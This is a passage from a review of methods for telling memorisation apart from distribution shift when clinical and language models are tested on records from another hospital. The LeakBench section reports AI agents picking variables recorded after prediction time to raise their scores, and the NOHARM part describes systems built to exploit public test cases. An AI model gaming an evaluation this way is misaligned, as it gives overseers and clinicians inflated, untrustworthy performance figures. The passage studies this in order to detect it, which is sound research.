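*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), a method developed for general language model benchmarks, takes this use of several models further. Its definition of "contamination" is unusual. A model counts as contaminated if its score on a benchmark is inflated in a way that does not carry over to a similar benchmark, whether or not the test questions were in its training data. This includes a model whose developers picked it from many candidates because it did well on the benchmark, but not a model that trained on the questions and gained nothing from them.

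The method starts by scoring about 20 reference models on both the suspect benchmark and a similar reference benchmark. The developers add an artificial model that guesses at random, which anchors the low end of the scale. ConStat sorts the scores on each benchmark separately and pairs them by rank, so the fifth-highest score on one goes with the fifth-highest on the other, even if they belong to different models. It then fits a smooth curve, *H*, through these pairs. For any score on the reference benchmark, the curve gives the score that one would expect on the suspect benchmark. The estimated inflation is the difference between the actual and the expected score:

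inflation = score on suspect benchmark − *H*(score on reference benchmark)

In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. For that score, the curve gives an expected score of 37% on the suspect benchmark, which is evidently harder. The model actually scores 72%, so the inflation is 35 percentage points.

ConStat uses bootstrap resampling to find out whether such a gap could be due to chance. It draws new sets of reference models and questions at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the inflation for each draw. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which models and questions were included. ConStat uses this spread to derive a lower bound for the inflation and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no inflation. The p-value in the illustration was 0.01%.

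The excess drop is a very simple version of the same calculation. It uses one reference model and assumes the expected home score is always the outside score plus a fixed number of points. Simulations by Dekoninck and colleagues show how such shortcuts can fail. Comparing the two raw scores produced false alarms when one benchmark was slightly easier. Correcting for the average and spread of the reference models' scores also failed when the true relationship between the two scores was curved.

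They then tested ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them. Using newly generated questions as the reference benchmark, ConStat detected 98% of these models, and its estimates closely matched the true inflation in their scores. But many had extreme inflation, of up to about 80 points. The one model this version of the test missed had a true inflation of 6.5 points, which ConStat estimated at 2.3. Inflation of 6.5 points would be large in a test of hospital records, so the high detection rate may not hold there.

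### Applying ConStat to hospital records

For hospitals, the suspect benchmark could be predicting death in MIMIC-IV, and the reference benchmark could be the same task in eICU. The reference models can include conventional risk models trained at other hospitals as well as language models, because ConStat needs only their scores. The bootstrap should resample patients rather than stays, because stays by the same patient are not independent. Jeanselme and colleagues resampled individual observations and note that this may understate the uncertainty about new patients.

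How much a positive result means depends on the kind of reference benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues tried rephrased questions, new questions of the same type, and entirely different benchmarks for the same skill. Another hospital's records are most like a different benchmark. They consider inflation relative to a different benchmark the least serious kind and the hardest to interpret. For example, they used ConStat to estimate that a small model called Phi-2 had 36 points of inflation on one mathematics benchmark relative to another. They suspect that the answer format was responsible, because the first benchmark let the model write out its reasoning and the second required an immediate choice. Differences in how two hospitals write their notes could similarly cause a false positive.

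Testing a model on reworded home records would avoid the differences between hospitals but miss much of the memorisation. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the exact wording of 100 test questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. They estimate that a test comparing each question with its paraphrase would miss 76% of the gain (interval 50% to 113%). A model that remembers a patient's outcome may likewise recognise a reworded record. Using records of different patients avoids this problem, which is a good reason to test at another hospital despite the added difficulty.

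ConStat also needs clean reference models, which are hard to find. If some of them were trained on the home records, the curve includes part of the inflation, and the test detects only what exceeds the group's norm. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that this makes false accusations less likely. It also makes memorisation easier to miss when most models were trained on the same records. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that ConStat is limited by its need for a defensible reference and that its evidence is statistical rather than causal. ConStat's definition of contamination covers even inflation from learning the home hospital's ordering habits, so a positive result can't show that the model has memorised any patient's record.

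### Auditing a general model

Li and colleagues, who built the EarlyDx benchmark, could not rule out that the two commercial language models they probed had already seen MIMIC text. For general models like these, the test across health systems checks for signs that exposure affected the score.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) tested how well language models judge errors in chest X-ray reports from the Boston hospital, and added reports from Open-i, an independent collection, to address worries about memorisation. A model that does equally well on both sets probably isn't relying on memory of the Boston reports, unless the Open-i reports are easier. A clean reference model can be used to check whether they are.

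Researchers can also build systems that exploit the test cases on purpose, to see what a positive result would look like. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, makes 30% of its cases public and keeps the rest private. Its developers built two systems to exploit the public cases, one of which had those cases and the expert recommendations in its prompt. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models under evaluation showed this pattern, which rules out wholesale copying of answers, but a model that remembered only a few cases would show a much smaller gap.

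### Auditing a model trained on the home system

When a model was openly trained on the home hospital's records, the tester already knows about the exposure and needs to measure how much of the score depends on it. The tester can often measure this better by comparing patients within that hospital than by comparing hospitals, because the developers may have kept some of its patients out of training. Stibbe and colleagues, for instance, trained models on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and compared how well the models reproduced the records of training patients and held-out patients.

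Testing on held-out patients splits the drop in performance into two parts. Suppose a model scores 84% on its training patients, 82% on held-out patients from the same hospital and 78% on patients from other hospitals. The 2-point drop from training to held-out patients is due to memorisation, as long as the two groups are otherwise alike. The further 4-point drop is due to differences between the hospitals, including the absence of local habits the model learned in training.

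The data has to be split by patient. Guo and colleagues let people with several admissions appear in both the training and test periods, because patients return to hospital in practice. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will perform in use, but in a test for memorisation, the model's memory of earlier admissions could affect the held-out score. Jeanselme and colleagues instead assigned each patient to only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

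If the original developers published no list of held-out patients, a tester with access to the data can train a reference model of the same design on a different set of patients from the home hospital that excludes the test patients. Both models then learn the hospital's practices equally well, so the effects of those practices should largely cancel out of the excess drop. These effects do not cancel out if the reference model was trained on data from anywhere else.

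### Reading the result

The table shows the four possible outcomes, where a drop means a fall in performance larger than chance would explain. Both models will probably drop in most real tests because hospitals differ in many ways, and the conclusion then depends on the size of the excess drop.

| Tested model | Reference model | Most natural reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
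| Drops | Does not drop | The tested model had an advantage at home, possibly from memorisation | It knew the home hospital's habits, or could not read the outside records properly |
| Drops | Drops | The outside records are harder, and only an excess drop points to memorisation | The reference model has also seen the home records, which hides memorisation |
| Does not drop | Does not drop | No sign of memorisation | The tested model has seen both datasets, or the effect is too small to detect |
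| Does not drop | Drops | The tested model copes better with a new hospital | The tested model has memorised outside records, or the reference model depended on the home hospital's habits |

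## What happens to models when they move to another health system?

Most models score lower in a new health system, but the drop in AUROC ranges from zero to more than 0.25. Researchers seldom check for this drop. *When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) cites a review of 572 intensive care prediction studies, only 84 of which tested their models on patients from other hospitals.

Researchers who test a model at another hospital usually want to know whether it would work there, not whether it has memorised anyone, so most keep the test patients out of the training data. Memory of those patients then can't raise the model's score at its original hospital, and any drop at the new one must come from differences between the hospitals. These studies are therefore poor tests for memorisation, but good evidence of how far a score can fall without it.

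### Models moved without retraining

The widest range of results comes from a single model, which Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Foundation models for electronic health records*. They trained it on MIMIC-IV stays from 2008 to 2019 and then ran it at the University of Chicago Medical Center. The model first learned to predict the next event in a patient's record. It then used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, a later move to intensive care, and later mechanical ventilation. The test covered 90,240 stays in Boston and 53,991 in Chicago.

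Burkhart and colleagues made the predictions in two ways. In the simpler version, they left the model unchanged and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, to its internal summary of each stay. In the fine-tuned version, they trained the whole model further on each outcome. Both versions learned only from MIMIC-IV. They then trained the fine-tuned version further on 6,997 Chicago stays.

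| Outcome | Simpler version, Boston → Chicago | Fine-tuned version, Boston → Chicago | Fine-tuned version in Chicago after extra training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 → 0.878 | 0.910 → 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Long stay | 0.783 → 0.651 | 0.789 → 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Move to intensive care | 0.795 → 0.529 | 0.795 → 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Ventilation | 0.853 → 0.610 | 0.867 → 0.675 | 0.808 |

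The fine-tuned version predicted death as well in Chicago as in Boston, but its AUROC for ventilation fell by 19 points. Nobody in the Boston test set had a stay in the training data, so memory of the test patients cannot explain the drop. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that hospitals everywhere document death clearly, while the use of intensive care and ventilation depends on local policies and free beds. The Chicago records also begin in March 2020, so the model faced pandemic conditions as well as a new hospital.

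The extra training gives a rough idea of how well a model could do in Chicago. It raised the AUROC for ventilation to 0.808, so the Chicago records contained much of the information needed for that prediction, but the Boston model had not learned to use it. For death and long stays, the extra training made the model slightly worse, possibly because the patients used for it had all first come to the hospital in the opening weeks of the pandemic.

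The fine-tuned version of the model did no worse on Chicago patients who looked unlike those in Boston than on other Chicago patients. An algorithm for finding unusual records, trained on MIMIC-IV, flagged 48% of the Chicago test stays and only 9% of the Boston ones. For ventilation, the fine-tuned version's AUROC was 0.682 on the flagged Chicago stays and 0.653 on the rest.

In the blood pressure study by Azam and Singh, the model was no longer useful when it moved to another health system. They trained a combination of standard machine-learning models on 7,167 MIMIC-III patients to estimate average systolic pressure from other measurements, then tested it on 1,060 eICU patients. They report R-squared, the share of the variation in blood pressure that a model explains. It is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that predicts the average for everyone, and negative for one that does worse than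 predicting the average.

The 22-variable model's R-squared fell from 0.248 in Boston to −0.024 in eICU. Six of the variables had no usable match in eICU, so Azam and Singh had filled them in with typical Boston values. To test whether this caused the failure, they trained another model on only the 16 variables that both databases contain. Its R-squared fell further, from 0.214 to −0.115.

They conclude that the filled-in values were not the main problem. That may be right, but the two results are hard to compare. The 16-variable model had the smaller typical error in eICU, 17.3 mmHg against 18.7. R-squared also depends on how much blood pressure varies among the patients tested. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 16.4 mmHg for one test and 18.5 for the other, so the two tests probably used different groups of patients.

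Neither model was useful in the new hospitals, and a simple linear correction of the predictions raised R-squared to only 0.024. Azam and Singh did not split any patient's data between training and testing in Boston, so memory of the test patients is unlikely to explain the failure. But they did not train a model on eICU, so it is unclear how well the same variables could have predicted blood pressure there.

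ICare-DT, a forecasting model by Li and colleagues, was moved in the opposite direction, from eICU to Boston, and kept one ability but lost another. It learned from 140,473 eICU stays. Every hour it reads the latest measurements and forecasts whether a vital sign, such as heart rate, will cross its average in the training data. The team tested whether new measurements helped by comparing these updated forecasts with ones the model had made from the first six hours of the stay. On new eICU patients, updating raised the AUROC by 7 to 15 points in all 12 combinations of vital sign and time window. On 14,211 MIMIC-IV stays in Boston, without retraining, updating raised it by 3 to 11 points in 8 of the 9 combinations that the team could score.

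The team also compared the model with a simpler forecast, the patient's last measured value. This is a clean baseline because it involves no training on hospital data. On eICU, ICare-DT beat it in 11 of 12 combinations, by a median of 4.4 points. In Boston, the model was better in one combination and worse in two, and its median AUROC was 1.1 points lower. The model could still use new measurements, but it had lost its advantage over the last measured value.

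ICare-DT's predictions of death are harder to interpret. Their AUROC was 0.798 in eICU and 0.687 in MIMIC-IV. The eICU figure is for death in the intensive care unit within 48 hours. The MIMIC-IV figure is for death at any point in a hospital stay whose intensive care part ended within 48 hours, because the MIMIC-IV data, as converted for the study, do not give the time of death. The 11-point difference therefore reflects both the change of hospital and the change in the outcome being predicted.

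A model trained on many hospitals may be easier to move than one trained on a single hospital. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* tests whether models predict death better when given which measurements staff took and when, in addition to the results. When the models were trained on MIMIC-III, this information improved predictions for later Boston patients but not for eICU patients, where the AUROC was 0.819 without it and 0.818 with it. When they were trained on eICU, it improved predictions both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. It still helped when the eICU training group was cut to 7,762 patients, the size of the MIMIC-III group, so the variety of hospitals seems to have made the difference rather than the number of patients.

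### Imported models compared with local ones

Some researchers compare the imported model with a model trained at the new hospital, using the same patients for both so that the cases are equally difficult. But this comparison can't show whether memorised records raised the imported model's score at its home hospital, because it doesn't involve that hospital.

Jeanselme and colleagues ran a Mamba model that another team had trained on Stanford records at Columbia University's medical center in New York. They left the model unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to its output, using up to 100,000 labelled Columbia records per task. Across the tasks in their benchmark, the imported model did consistently worse than a Mamba model trained at Columbia. It also did worse than the best conventional model built for each task.

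The Columbia Mamba predicted death in hospital less well than the best conventional model, with an AUROC of 0.882 compared with 0.914. Jeanselme and colleagues had excluded the test patients from its training data, so its advantage over the imported version must come from having learned what Columbia's patients and records look like, rather than from memorising the test patients. As they point out, this is one imported model at one outside hospital, so it doesn't show that all such models fail to transfer.

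Guo and colleagues found a much smaller gap, even though they moved their model, PORTER, from a children's hospital in Toronto to the adult patients of MIMIC. PORTER uses a text description of each medical event instead of a code, and it had a mean AUROC of 0.823 across 36 tasks. A conventional model from Toronto, which could not process most of the MIMIC codes, reached 0.810, and a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.848.

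Some of the local model's 2.5-point lead over PORTER could come from memorisation. Returning patients could appear in both the training and the test data, so the MIMIC-trained model may have learned from earlier admissions of patients in the test data, which the Toronto models could not have done. However, familiarity with the hospital would also produce such a lead, and the study has no comparison that separates the two effects.

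The gap is also small partly because Guo and colleagues fitted every model's final prediction step on MIMIC patients. They tested a version of PORTER that replaced each event description with a random string of numbers, which removed any sign that two differently worded descriptions meant the same thing. It still reached 0.812 in MIMIC. Fitting the last step locally can evidently make up for a lot of missing information about what events mean, so it can also hide how much performance the model lost in the move.

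Further local training narrows the gap even between countries. Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, trained a separate model for each outcome on the insurance records of 3.98 million people in Taiwan, then trained these models further on MIMIC-IV. For comparison, Zhang gave some models their initial training on MIMIC-IV instead and gave others no initial training.

| Outcome in MIMIC-IV | From scratch | Initial training in Taiwan | Initial training in Boston |
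|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.855 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.625 | 0.633 | 0.637 |

Initial training on the Taiwanese records provided about two-thirds to three-quarters of the benefit of initial training on Boston records. The rest of the benefit probably reflects differences in coding, care and population, although the Taiwanese data were also much larger and ended in 2013. It does not come from memorised records of the Boston test patients, because none of them were in the training data.

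The gap can be much larger when a model gets no local training. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, trained a model on eICU patients from three regions of the United States and tested it on patients from the Midwest. It predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than guessing. A model of the same design trained on Midwestern patients, which they call the oracle, reached 0.693. The gap was much smaller for predictions of the next visit's diagnoses, where the model's ten most likely diagnoses included 71% of the correct ones, against 79% for the oracle.

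Their own method, which is designed to ignore features typical of particular groups of patients, reached 0.621 for readmission without using any Midwestern training data, closing 60% of the gap. The records from the other three regions must have contained useful information about readmission that the standard model had not learned in a transferable form.

It is unclear how much of the original 18-point gap is due to the move, because the oracle may have had an unfair advantage. Hu and colleagues write that the test set was new to every model except the oracle. This may mean that the oracle had trained on the patients it was tested on, in which case some of its lead would come from memorisation. Its AUROC of 0.693 suggests that it had not simply memorised their outcomes, but memorisation could still have had a smaller effect.

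The same study found gaps of this size without a change of hospital. In MIMIC-III, a model trained on patients with public insurance and tested on patients with private insurance predicted death after discharge with an AUROC of 0.550, against 0.706 for the oracle. In MIMIC-IV, a model trained on earlier patients and tested on those admitted after 2017 reached 0.591, against 0.689. The caveat about the oracle applies here too, but a tester who compares a home dataset of mostly older patients on public insurance with an outside dataset of younger, privately insured ones could see a large drop from the difference in patients alone.

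### Language models on records from two hospitals

For general language models, the most informative comparison is between MIMIC, which may be in their training data, and private records, which almost certainly are not. In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the same diagnostic task on 2,500 cases from MIMIC and 2,500 from the private records of Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital in China.

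In this task, one language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient, using the patient's record to answer questions. After ten questions about symptoms and medical history, the doctor model lists the most likely diseases. The main score is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis comes first.

| Model | MIMIC | Private Chinese records |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model | 24% | 36% |
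| OpenBioLLM, a medical language model | 14% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues' agent, trained on each hospital's own records | 31% | 49% |

All three did better on the private records. Any boost that memorisation gave the MIMIC scores was too small to offset the greater difficulty of the MIMIC cases. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower scores to MIMIC's patients being in intensive care, with complex conditions that are hard to diagnose from the history alone. The Chinese records cover outpatients and all departments.

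Comparing the models with each other removes some of this difference. DeepSeek R1 scored 12 points higher on the private records than on MIMIC, and OpenBioLLM scored 15 points higher. With OpenBioLLM as the reference model, DeepSeek R1 gained 3 points less than expected, which counts as an excess drop of 3 points. Chance could produce a difference of that size with this many cases. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because nobody has shown that OpenBioLLM was not trained on MIMIC text.

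The conversation format makes it hard for a model to use any memory it has. A model that had memorised a MIMIC record would see only the details it asked about, which may not be enough to identify the patient. In another part of the study, DeepSeek R1 received complete MIMIC records and gave the correct diagnosis in 38% of cases. This is fairly good evidence that it could not recall most of these patients' diagnoses, but it doesn't rule out that it remembered a small share of them.

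The agent's scores show the value of training on a hospital's own records. At the Chinese hospital, the agent beat Qwen 2.5, the language model it was built on, by 15 points. On MIMIC, it beat DeepSeek R1, the best model without such training, by 7 points. Both tests used new cases from the hospital where the agent was trained, so neither shows how much of the improvement would remain at another hospital.

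Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, tested a specialised language model on records from a second health system. They trained EHR-R1 on millions of examples from MIMIC-IV, a Boston database, and compared it with general models on 18 yes-or-no predictions from the same database. Its mean AUROC was 0.952, compared with about 0.825 for the best general model, Qwen3-235B. They then tested EHR-R1 without further training on the 14 tasks of Stanford's EHRSHOT benchmark, and report an AUROC 10% higher than the baseline models'. Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, its lead at Stanford was at most 0.10, compared with nearly 0.13 in Boston.

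We would expect the smaller lead at Stanford if some of the advantage in Boston came from familiarity or memory. But this is weak evidence because the tasks differ between the two sites, and those with the largest leads in Boston may have no counterpart at Stanford. In Boston, EHR-R1 predicted who would return to the emergency department within three days with an AUROC of 0.901, while Qwen2.5-72B, a general model, scored 0.554, which is close to chance. For death in hospital, EHR-R1's lead over the best general model was much smaller, at 0.979 against 0.903.

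General medical knowledge seems to help little with the emergency department prediction, so EHR-R1 must have learned something specific from MIMIC-IV. The model could have learned a real pattern in how patients return, a practice at that hospital, or an accidental clue in the input, or it could have memorised the outcomes of particular patients. EHRSHOT has no matching task, so the Stanford test cannot narrow down these possibilities.

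### How large an excess drop can be without memorisation

None of these ten studies was designed to detect memorisation. The table shows what each one used for comparison and how well it could have distinguished memorisation from distribution shift.

| Study | Move | Comparison | Could it separate memory from distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkhart and colleagues | Boston to Chicago | Home score, and a version with extra training in Chicago | The drop is distribution shift, as all test patients were new |
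| Azam and Singh | Boston to eICU | Home score only | Memory is unlikely, but there is no reference model |
| Li and colleagues (ICare-DT) | eICU to Boston | Home score, and the last measured value | The drop is distribution shift, as all test patients were new |
| *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* | Boston to eICU, and the reverse | The same models without observation patterns | No, it measures the value of one kind of information |
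| Jeanselme and colleagues | Stanford to Columbia | Local model and conventional models | The gap is distribution shift, and there is no home score |
| Guo and colleagues | Toronto to Boston | Local model | No, the local model may have seen some test patients before |
| Zhang | Taiwan to Boston | Local model, and a model with no initial training | The gap is not memory of test patients |
| Hu and colleagues | Three US regions to the Midwest | Local model (the oracle) | No, the oracle may have seen the test patients |
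| Sun and colleagues | MIMIC and private Chinese records | Several language models | No, none of the models is known to be clean |
| Liao and colleagues | Boston to Stanford | General language models | No, the tasks differ |

Studies in which memorisation played no part can test the assumption behind the excess drop, which is that the move alone lowers both models' scores by the same amount. Burkhart and colleagues' two versions are a good check because they started from the same model, learned from the same Boston patients and scored similarly there, and neither had trained on the test patients. If the assumption holds, their excess drop should be close to zero.

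When the simpler version is the tested model and the fine-tuned version is the reference, the excess drop is 2.8 points for death, 5.1 for ventilation, 8.6 for a move to intensive care and 9.3 for a long stay. ICare-DT gives a similar result with the last measured value as the reference. The model went from 4.4 points ahead of that reference in eICU to 1.1 points behind it in Boston, an excess drop of about 5.5 points, although the two medians cover slightly different sets of vital signs.

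An excess drop of five points, or even nine, is therefore not good evidence of memorisation on its own. Before attributing it to memorisation, a tester would need several clean models with smaller and more consistent drops on the same task. Predictions of death in hospital had the smallest excess drop in the Chicago study, so a few points of memorisation would stand out more there than in predictions of intensive care or length of stay. Even death is not always a stable target, as the large gap between insurance groups in MIMIC-III shows, so the tester should measure the ordinary drop for each pair of datasets.

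## What else can make a score fall, and what can hide memorisation?

A reference model corrects only for causes that affect both models equally. The University of Chicago study found an excess drop of up to nine points without any memory of the test patients. Conversely, a model that has memorised many patients can show no drop.

### Differences between the patients

Case mix, the make-up of a patient group by age, illness and severity, can change a model's AUROC even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose half of the home patients have a 10% risk of dying and the other half a 90% risk. A model that gives each patient the correct risk has an AUROC of 0.90. If the risks for the two halves at the outside hospital are 30% and 70%, an equally correct model has an AUROC of only 0.70, because the patients who die there look more like those who survive.

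*Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* reports that a model for predicting falls had an AUROC of 0.825 in older people, its original target group, 0.777 in working-age users of mental health services, and 0.696 in those with learning disabilities. Case mix may not be the only cause of these lower scores, since the study suggests that the usual predictors may relate differently to falls in people with learning disabilities.

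Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, describe two checks for case mix. One is to compare how widely the model's predicted risks vary in each dataset, since a wider spread makes patients easier to rank. The other is to train a classifier to guess which dataset a patient came from, using the model's input variables and the outcome. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the two groups are very alike. (They call this classifier a "membership model", but it has nothing to do with whether a record was in a model's training data.)

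They tried both checks on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg veins, developed on 1,295 patients in primary care. In one outside group, the classifier's AUROC was 0.56 and the spread of predicted risks was almost the same as in the original group. Differences in the measured patient characteristics could hardly have caused a large drop in the diagnostic model's AUROC there. In two other groups, the classifier's AUROC was 0.71 and 0.68, and the predicted risks varied more widely. That extra spread would tend to raise the diagnostic model's AUROC, so it could hide a drop in a test for memorisation.

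### Local habits and missing codes

Hospitals differ in which tests their staff order and how they code the results, and models learn these patterns. Zhang and Li (*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, 2026) trained models on records from three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. A simple classifier could identify a patient's hospital 72% of the time from a standard model's internal summary of the patient.

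Zhang and Li then trained a model to predict outcomes while discarding information about the hospital. The classifier's accuracy fell to 40%. The model's AUROC at the new hospital was 0.842, compared with 0.819 for the standard model. Their scores at the original hospitals were almost equal (0.867 and 0.865). The drop between hospitals therefore shrank from 4.6 points to 2.5, which suggests that local habits caused nearly half of it. This evidence is weak because Zhang and Li do not name the hospital systems and others cannot repeat the test.

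Converting records to a common format does not remove differences in test-ordering habits. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* used three databases in the OMOP format, which made the codes uniform, but each database captured different data, so some variables could still be missing from some of them. To check for ordering habits, a tester can rescore both models on measurements that nearly every patient has, such as heart rate and blood pressure. If the excess drop disappears, ordering habits are a likely cause. However, any reduction to shared variables may also remove the effect of memorisation.

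A model may also have to ignore events whose codes it never learned, as the Toronto model did with 69% of the events in MIMIC. The effect on performance varies. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of death at 12 Chinese hospitals, leaving each hospital out of training in turn. Between 14% and 37% of a hospital's patients had a code new to the model, but the AUROC among these patients was still 0.84 to 0.96. In an artificial dataset where such patients' outcomes were unrelated to the information the model could read, the AUROC was about 0.5.

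A tester can separately score patients with and without codes missing from the model's vocabulary. If the excess drop is just as large among patients without missing codes, those codes are not the main cause. The tester can also replace detailed codes with broader categories. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, found that BioBERT, a biomedical language model, matched codes to their parent category 85% of the time at the broadest level but only 59% at the finest. Broader categories are easier to transfer, but they remove rare details that could trigger memorised information.

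### Writing style and placeholders

A model that writes text can score lower at a new hospital because that hospital words its reports differently. In *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026) built a model that writes reports on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They trained one version at Massachusetts General Hospital and another at Brigham and Women's Hospital, and tested both on the same patients from Massachusetts General.

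| Model | ROUGE-1 (shared words) | BERTScore (similar meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at Massachusetts General | 0.557 | 0.870 |
| Trained at Brigham and Women's | 0.359 | 0.802 |

Word overlap fell by 36%, but similarity of meaning fell by only 8%. The local version had not trained on the test patients, so memorisation cannot explain its higher scores. Pradeepkumar and colleagues conclude that the imported version kept much of the reports' meaning but did not reproduce the local style. Massachusetts General also had more types of EEG visit and more reports with several sections.

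Even poor reports score highly on BERTScore, so its small fall is weak evidence that the imported version kept the content. In the same study, a general language model that received the patient's history but no EEG scored 0.798, almost as high as the imported version. The imported version may therefore have lost much of the content as well as the style. A tester could instead check specific findings, such as whether the recording was abnormal and which side of the brain was affected. This check depends less on wording than ROUGE-1 does and would help to distinguish a change of style from a loss of memorised text.

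Placeholders for removed names and other words can also affect a score. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, replaced diagnosis names in patient summaries with a placeholder to stop a classifier from using them. But the classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, because the placeholder gave it a new clue. Deleting the names did not have this effect.

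De-identification leaves marks in the text, such as the three underscores in MIMIC-IV's notes or the row of asterisks in an example from the EEG reports. A model could learn to use the number and position of the underscores in MIMIC-IV's Boston notes, then score lower elsewhere because that clue is missing. Testers can check for this by deleting the marks from both datasets and scoring the models again.

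### Different definitions of the outcome

Two datasets may use the same name for different outcomes. For example, one may count only deaths in hospital, while the other also counts deaths in the month after discharge. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 at its home hospital, and a fifth of the patients with the outcome at the outside hospital would not have it under the home definition. If the model ranks these patients no better than chance, its AUROC falls to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78.

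Health systems can record an outcome differently even when they define it the same way. Bao and colleagues had data from 14 Chinese hospitals but excluded two for recording implausibly few deaths. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, a review of brain injury models, treats differences in how and when researchers assess the outcome as more serious than a difference in setting. The best check is to apply the outside system's definition to the home records. If the home score falls by a similar amount, the definition explains the drop.

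### Information from after the prediction time

Leakage within a record happens when the input includes information that staff recorded after the time of the prediction, such as a final billing diagnosis. Suppose a tester asks the model for Ruth's diagnosis as of her third day in hospital but gives it the record of her whole stay, which includes a later order for six weeks of intravenous antibiotics. The model can infer endocarditis from that order without having memorised her record, but it loses this clue if the outside hospital's records stop on the third day.

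LeakBench tests whether AI agents make this mistake when they build models to predict death in hospital. The agent chooses the input variables, and the software checks whether each one would have been available at prediction time. For MIMIC-IV, the model predicts 24 hours after admission, so it can use early laboratory results but not the length of stay, procedures or laboratory results from the whole stay. The software traces each calculated variable to its sources and rejects any variable without a declared source. It then refits the model without the leaking variables to measure how much they raised the score. Other checks cover the accuracy of the predicted risks, differences between hospitals, unknown codes and clinical usefulness.

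Agents often choose leaking variables because these improve the score. In September 2026, agents based on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra used them in all ten runs when told only to maximise the score, and in none of ten runs when told to predict at admission. In August, agents based on DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o still used leaking variables in nine and four of ten runs, respectively, when told to predict at admission, though Bao and colleagues do not have full logs of those runs. A simple selection algorithm with no language model also chose every leaking variable in all ten of its runs.

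In MIMIC-IV, with 430,731 admissions, leakage raised the AUROC by 0.07 and the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 0.38. The AUPRC reflects how many of the flagged patients die, so it is much more sensitive to leakage when deaths are rare. If the outside records lacked the leaking variables, a tester could see the AUROC fall by about 0.07 without any memorisation.

Checking for suspicious variable names is not enough to prevent this. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking variables harmless-sounding names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, a name-based filter missed them in all ten runs, but tracing the variables' sources still caught them. Tracing depends on correct information about when each variable becomes available, and clinical experts have not yet checked the labels that LeakBench uses.

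### Hindsight in the case description

Leakage is harder to spot in text. Many diagnostic tests for language models use cases written from discharge summaries, which clinicians write when they already know the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. They gave four language models different descriptions of the same patients and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

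| Description | Average accuracy | With diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |
| Summary written by a language model from the discharge notes | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Sex and main complaint only | 25.2% | 20.1% |

Accuracy was 14 to 20 points higher with the descriptions based on discharge notes than with the reconstruction, and 11 to 18 points higher in a replication on 1,091 other patients. Deleting the diagnosis terms barely changed these gaps, because many other words point to the answer. "Melena", for example, means black, tarry stools and suggests bleeding in the gut.

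The gaps are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because a doctor could have learned some of the extra details by talking to the patient on arrival, and MIMIC-IV has no notes from that conversation. Memorisation probably explains little of the gaps, even though the language models may have seen MIMIC text. A simple text classifier had gaps of 15 and 22 points, and it could not have memorised the test patients because it was trained on other patients.

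Some of these tests also use a language model to generate results for examinations that the patient never had. Developers worry that these results will reveal the diagnosis if the model is given it. Zhu and colleagues found that including the diagnosis made the simulated laboratory results at most 1.4 points more useful for identifying the disease, and that the case description had a much larger effect.

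A test that compares diagnoses from the emergency doctors' notes in ER-REASON with diagnoses from MIMIC discharge histories could show a drop of up to about 20 points even if the model had memorised nothing. The input should therefore come from the same stage of care in both datasets.

A reference model would remove much of this false drop, but not necessarily all of it. The five language models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 12.4 to 16.7 points higher when they read the summary instead of the reconstruction. This gain could therefore differ by as much as four points between two clean models, although some of the range is probably due to chance.

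### How memorisation can go unnoticed

A raw comparison can miss memorisation if the outside patients are easier. If memorisation adds three points at home but easier patients add five outside, the model scores two points higher outside. This danger is realistic, because *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* tested rules for assessing children after torso injuries, and most did slightly better on the outside dataset. Three did much worse, however, so a reference model cannot always correct for an easier dataset.

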